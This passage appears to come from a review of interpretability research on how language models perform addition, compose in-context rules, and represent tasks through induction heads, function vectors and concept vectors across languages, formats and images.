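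When a model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the answer, 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but they can be combined because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The paths can run in parallel, so together they need hardly more layers than the longer path alone.

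Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in a simplified stand-in for the model, so the paths in their diagram are hypotheses about the model itself and need an intervention to confirm them. If the two paths are separate, replacing the signal for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9" should change the answer's last digit from 5 to 8 but not its rough size. If both change, the paths are less separate than the diagram shows.

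Models may not all add in the same way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it, like the hand of a clock. The position around a circle can track the last digit and the position along the helix can track size, so this may partly be another description of the same split. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) found that a small one-layer transformer learned to work on each digit of the answer in a separate parallel stream.

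Working out digits in parallel becomes difficult when one digit depends on a long chain of others. The tens digits add up to 9 in both 345 + 254 and 345 + 257, but the first sum is 599 and the second is 602. A model must write the first digit first, and it can't work out from the tens digits alone whether to write 5 or 6. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that language models fail in such cases because they look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. An intervention also revealed a specialised pathway for detecting a carry from the next digit.

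### How models learn to combine parts

A model can't have memorised an answer if the rules are new in every prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words, with different words and endings each time. One prompt defines "big" as -or, "small" as -il, "one" as -um and "many" as -nak. After examples of three combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", the model has to complete "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

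Of the 17 models tested, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight clearly favored the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model favored, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

The researchers then followed models through training. At each stage, they blocked the model's attention either to the misleading ending, -um, or to the word "many" in the question, and compared how much each block changed the balance between the two answers. In OLMo-2-7B, the events came in this order:

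| Event | Amount of training text |
|---|---|
| "Many" begins to matter more than the misleading ending | 336 to 630 billion tokens |
| Accuracy with four choices rises above chance | About 1.5 trillion tokens |
| The model can write the right form without being given choices | About 3.6 trillion tokens |

The model could apply each definition separately and reproduce the combinations shown in the prompt long before it could combine the definitions itself with above-chance accuracy. Most, but not all, of the other training runs that rose above chance showed a similar order. In one older OLMo run, the shift towards the requested word became permanent only after accuracy had risen. Eleven of the sixteen series of training checkpoints never rose above chance.

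A model that still copies combinations from the prompt can use the question to choose among them, but it rarely builds a new one. The researchers replaced the internal state at the word for the requested value with the state for the other value. Every model then switched to the combination that matched the other value if the prompt had shown that combination. If the prompt had not shown it, the Pythia models, which still copied, rarely switched, while the other models did so on a substantial share of prompts.

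To stop a small model from copying the misleading ending, the researchers penalised ten attention heads for attending to it. The heads almost stopped doing so, but the model still could not write the right form. Further training worked much better when 3% of the training data was texts that define endings and then use them. Before this training, SmolLM2-1.7B gave the copied answer 82% of the combined probability of the copied and right answers. That share fell to almost zero within 50 million tokens, and the model later wrote the right form almost every time. In a smaller model, these texts worked equally well if every combination the model had to write had already appeared in the text.

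The models learned a fairly narrow skill. Five larger models trained on the same kind of text did not improve on other tests of combining rules, by criteria the researchers had set beforehand, and some got worse. A model that succeeds on made-up endings is therefore combining the parts of that task, but it may not combine the parts of others.

A composite task can be new to a model even when its parts are familiar. In the theory of Tong and colleagues, a task that never occurred in training as a whole has a prior of zero, so no number of demonstrations can make the predictor choose it. Their way out is to write the task as a plan of K known steps and call the model once for each. With N demonstrations, the total error is then at most

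sum over the K steps of (β_k × e^(−α_k N) + ε_k)

Here α_k is how quickly the demonstrations identify step k, β_k reflects how hard that step is to identify, and ε_k is the model's remaining error on it. More demonstrations shrink only the first term, so one step the model does badly can make the whole plan fail.

Tong and colleagues tested this with seven-digit addition, after training Llama-3.2-3B to add six-digit numbers. To add 1,234,567 and 2,345,678, for example, the model could add the first six digits of each to get 358,023, multiply by ten, and then add 7 + 8 to reach 3,580,245. After they trained it on each operation in a plan of this kind, it gave steadier probabilities to the correct steps. Another plan required intermediate seven-digit sums, which the model could not do reliably, and following that plan was worse than answering directly.

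Those steps are separate calls to the model, so the experiment doesn't test composition in a single forward pass. Off-by-one addition provides evidence of this, because models learn it from a few demonstrations and answer without writing out any steps. The task was probably absent from training or very rare, so a predictor that chooses only among whole tasks seen in training should have failed. A Bayesian explanation would need a prior that covers combinations of familiar functions, such as "add, then add one", as well as the tasks that appeared in training.

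## At what level of abstraction models represent tasks

To combine familiar functions in new ways, as in off-by-one addition, a model must represent them in a form that isn't tied to one prompt. How abstract a representation is depends on which changes to the prompt leave it intact. For example, a representation of "give the opposite" might stay the same when the prompt uses different words, but not when an instruction replaces the examples.

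### Copying the token that came next

Induction heads are the most concrete case. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. At each position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The vector at B now records that B came after A.
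2. At the second A, a head in a later layer looks for positions whose previous token was A. It finds B, attends to it and raises its logit.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it is abstract in one sense. But it needs an exact match.

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models also follow a looser rule, in which the earlier tokens only need to resemble A and B. Such a head could translate a sentence word by word by matching the current word to something similar in the other language. They suggest that induction heads account for most in-context learning, in the broad sense of using earlier text to predict later text.

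"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning. It rates its evidence for this as strong and causal in small models without feed-forward blocks, but only medium and correlational in large ones. One such correlation is that induction heads form in the same early phase of training in which most of the in-context learning ability appears. Anything else that models learn in that phase would show the same correlation.

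### Copying a word's meaning

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have heads that copy whole words. They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which enters the network as "w", "ax" and "wing". Their prompts repeated a random sequence that had ended with such a word. Just before the word was due again, they copied one head's output into a run where the word had not appeared earlier, and measured

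score = P("ax" after "w" | head's output copied) − P("ax" after "w" | nothing copied)

A head that copies only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". Feucht and colleagues call the heads with high scores concept induction heads, and they call ordinary induction heads token induction heads. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the end of the word.

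The effects of single heads are tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next best. Ablating whole groups of heads gives better evidence. The researchers gave the model a list of ten words and had it write a matching list, with these results in Llama-2-7B:

| Second list | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
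| The same random tokens | Accuracy collapses | Little effect |
| The same English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The model can copy English words by either route alone. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, although ablating concept heads in OLMo also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms too, so the two routes are less separate in that model. Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia was trained on far less text.

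With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have copied word for word, keeping most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Concept heads carry the content a task operates on, not the task itself. In one example, researchers took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching the outputs of function vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

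This division is not complete, because the top concept head in both Llama models is also the top function vector head.

### Instructions and examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task in different ways. To compare the task representations they produce, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions. As baselines, they used random strings of tokens, ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks in place of shuffled demonstrations. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

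The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations shared only 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is still well above chance, because two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. The cut-off may exaggerate the difference, since a head that ranks 15th for demonstrations and 25th for instructions counts as unshared. The ranking for instructions is probably less stable, because each head has a smaller effect.

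Davidson and colleagues also selected attention heads using one kind of prompt, either instructions or demonstrations, and built vectors from those heads' outputs on the other kind. These vectors usually worked better when the heads were selected with instructions and the outputs recorded on demonstrations than the other way around. In most models, adding an instruction vector and a demonstration vector together worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

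Yang and colleagues found much more overlap between instructions and examples in lexical task heads, whose outputs decode to words that describe the task. On average over 17 tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of these heads. The heads also produced similar signals for both. When the researchers patched the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt into a prompt with only the query, such as "Japan:", accuracy rose by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many heads.

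Both results can be true because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues looked for the heads with the largest effect on the answer, averaged over many tasks. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, based on the words their outputs decode to. This second method can select a head whose output decodes to words that name the task in both kinds of prompt, even if that head isn't among the 20 most influential. It can also miss an influential head whose signal doesn't decode to words.

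The lexical task heads restored between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Where they restored only 10%, other components must account for most of the performance, and those components may well depend on how the prompt presents the task. The 73% figure also comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly, where the shared signal is likely strongest. Applying both selection methods to the same prompts would show whether the few heads that Davidson and colleagues found in both sets are lexical task heads.

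### The kind of answer and the particular pairs

A model given a list of people and their sports can learn both that the answers are sports and that, for example, Tim's sport is basketball. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, calls the first the task schema and the second a binding, and argues that models handle them with separate mechanisms.

To test the schema, Kim took the output of a late feed-forward block from a prompt that pairs names with foods and patched it into a prompt that pairs names with sports. The total probability of 50 food words rose in every trial. To test binding, Kim used two prompts that paired Tim with different sports and copied the whole residual stream at layer 22 from the first prompt to the second. The model then gave the sport from the first prompt 62% of the time.

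This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the two patches changed different parts of the network and were scored differently. Any rise in the probability of food words counted as a success for the schema, while a binding had to become the model's top answer to count. A better test would measure how each patch affects both the kind of answer and the particular pairing. If the mechanisms are separate, it should be possible to change either one without the other.

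The patches were also late in the network. The binding test used OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, so the state at layer 22 probably already favoured an answer. The patch could have copied "basketball" itself rather than the link between Tim and basketball.

There is better evidence that late layers carry the kind of answer. On average over eight models, patching from another prompt about sports preserved 114% of the demonstrations' effect, while patching from a prompt about a different category preserved 1%. But a state that makes all sports more likely could produce this result without representing any rule that links names to sports.

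Kim also argues that prior knowledge interferes with bindings by misdirecting attention, not by competing directly as an answer. This argument rests on 11 failures. The model gave another answer from the demonstrations in eight of them and its usual answer in none. In one place, Kim reports success rates of 83% for answers the model already favoured and 42% for those it didn't, but the discussion reverses these figures.

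### Other languages and answer formats

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted function vectors from prompts that translate English words into French, German or Spanish. Adding any of these vectors to a prompt without examples moved the correct translations up the model's ranking in all ten languages tested.

For "password", adding a vector to Gemma-2-2B raised the probability of an Italian word by 0.11, a French one by 0.05 and a Spanish one by 0.03. None of the source prompts used Italian, so the vector must represent something more general than "translate into French". Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream worsened translation into other languages as well, but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two points.

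This seems to conflict with the patching results of Feucht and colleagues, in which function vector heads determined the language of the answer. But a vector could carry both a general signal to translate and a signal for a particular language. When the prompt doesn't specify a language, the general signal would help translation into every language. Rankings also don't show which language the model would answer in, because a word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement but still wouldn't be the answer.

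A model's representation of a task can depend more on the answer format than on the language. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

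They then looked for heads that respond to the relation regardless of format. For each head, they measured how well the similarity of its outputs on two prompts predicted whether the prompts used the same relation, across all pairs of prompts. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models tested, the top 20 heads by this measure included at most 4 of the top 20 function vector heads.

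To see what each vector does when tasks compete, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two translations from English to French. In one prompt, the first three examples were antonyms and the query was "salty". Llama-3.1-70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most when they added an antonym vector.

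| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Concept vectors can therefore shift the balance between two tasks whatever format they come from. Their similarity across formats is expected, because the researchers selected the heads for it. The steering results are more informative, because the researchers did not use them to select the heads.

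However, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt gave no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already indicates. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) also found that concept vectors can contain the right relation even when the model's answer is wrong.

Function vectors for open questions and multiple choice may differ because the tasks themselves differ, rather than because the model fails to abstract. If a task is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, giving an antonym is a different task from giving the letter that labels an antonym, and a state that drives the next token has to reflect that difference.

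### From text to images

Some models accept images as well as text. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested whether task vectors from text also work on images. They took a vector from text examples such as "Greece: Athens" and patched it into a run where the query was an image. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including naming a country's capital and a food's colour.

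| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | Not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% |

Always giving the most common answer in the examples would score 14%. When text examples came before an image in an ordinary prompt, the models often just described the image. The vector worked much better, so the models could apply the task to images but often failed to do so from the prompt alone.

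LLaVA and Idefics2 are based on language models trained only on text. Vectors from those language models worked at least as well on images, with 37% accuracy in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2. The functions must therefore be general enough to work on a country whether it is given as a word or a picture. This doesn't show that image examples and text examples lead to the same task state.

The language models' vectors had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with the vision-language models' vectors for the same tasks. Even vectors for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.58, so high similarity alone can be misleading. For example, *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities of 0.85 to 0.96 between vectors from five languages, but part of that similarity may be unrelated to detecting emotions.

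Low similarity between vectors can also be misleading. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), emotion vectors from text and those from images had a similarity of only about 0.25 in Qwen3-VL, but affected its responses to images similarly.

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) compared multimodal models on the same tasks in text and images. Without examples, the models did about as well with images as with text, but with a few examples they did much worse with images. Wang and Li conclude that the models don't reliably apply the learned mapping to the query, which fits the gap between prompting and patching that Luo and colleagues found.

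Other recent tests concern concepts or general reasoning rather than particular tasks. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), concept vectors derived from text had on average 84% of the effect of image-derived vectors when one model, UniAR, generated images. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), vectors derived from text-only problems raised average scores on image benchmarks by one to two points.

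### Are the tasks that researchers name the model's own units?

The answer may depend on whether one describes the model by layers or by individual components. Request-patching worked cleanly at one or two layers of Pythia-2.8b, although the components that retrieved the answer varied greatly between prompts. These results are compatible because the swap requires the request to have reached the last position by that layer, regardless of which heads brought it there or use it afterwards. The description by layers predicts the effect of a swap but not the effect of removing a particular head.

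A successful swap doesn't show that the model has a unit for "capitals" either. Researchers choose the label and average the model's states over prompts that fit it, so they get a "capitals" vector whether or not the model has such a unit. The average of two copying tasks' vectors worked for both tasks, even though that mixture is not a natural unit.

Research on relations, such as a country's capital or a company's CEO, suggests that some labels may be too fine. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximated the step from a subject to its answer with a linear map:

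answer's state ≈ W × subject's state + b

For almost half of the relations, this map gave the model's own answer more than 60% of the time. But *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a map fitted to one relation often works for others. It concludes that such maps mostly extract broad properties, such as country or gender, rather than the specific relation.

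*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that responses to a neutral prompt that doesn't mention the relation predict much of the variation in how well these maps work. The paper suggests that the maps work when the subject readily evokes the answer, as "Japan" might evoke "Tokyo" even when the prompt doesn't ask for the capital.

These maps are researchers' approximations, so they don't show that the model lacks a finer representation. A model that answers questions about both capitals and currencies must distinguish the two somewhere.

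Other task labels may be too broad or combine several units. Function vectors for antonyms depend on the answer format. Li and colleagues found that models represent a task differently when it is part of a larger task than when they do it alone. "Translate into French" seems to combine a general signal to translate with a choice of language. The heads that add one in off-by-one addition also serve several other tasks.

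To test whether "capital" is a unit, an experimenter could extract a state from examples that include "Turkey: Ankara", which rules out "largest city", and apply it to other countries and prompts. Several results would count against the label:

| Result | What the unit might be instead |
|---|---|
| For Australia, the state produces "Sydney", although the model answers "Canberra" to an ordinary question | Something broader, such as a country's best-known city |
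| Removing the state harms answers in lists of pairs but not in full sentences | Something narrower, tied to the format |
| One part of the state can be swapped to ask for a state's capital instead of a country's, and another to ask for the largest city | Several units that combine to form the task |

The second result would need a check for backup components. If the label is right, the state should work in every format and not affect related tasks. The currency control by Yang and colleagues tests part of this prediction.

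A less biased approach would start without task labels. It could swap states between many individual prompts, group the prompts by which swaps preserve the right answer, and only then compare the groups with the researchers' tasks. If prompts about capitals regularly split into several groups, or formed one group with prompts about other cities, the model would not be representing "capital" as a single, distinct task, even if the label were convenient for the experiment.
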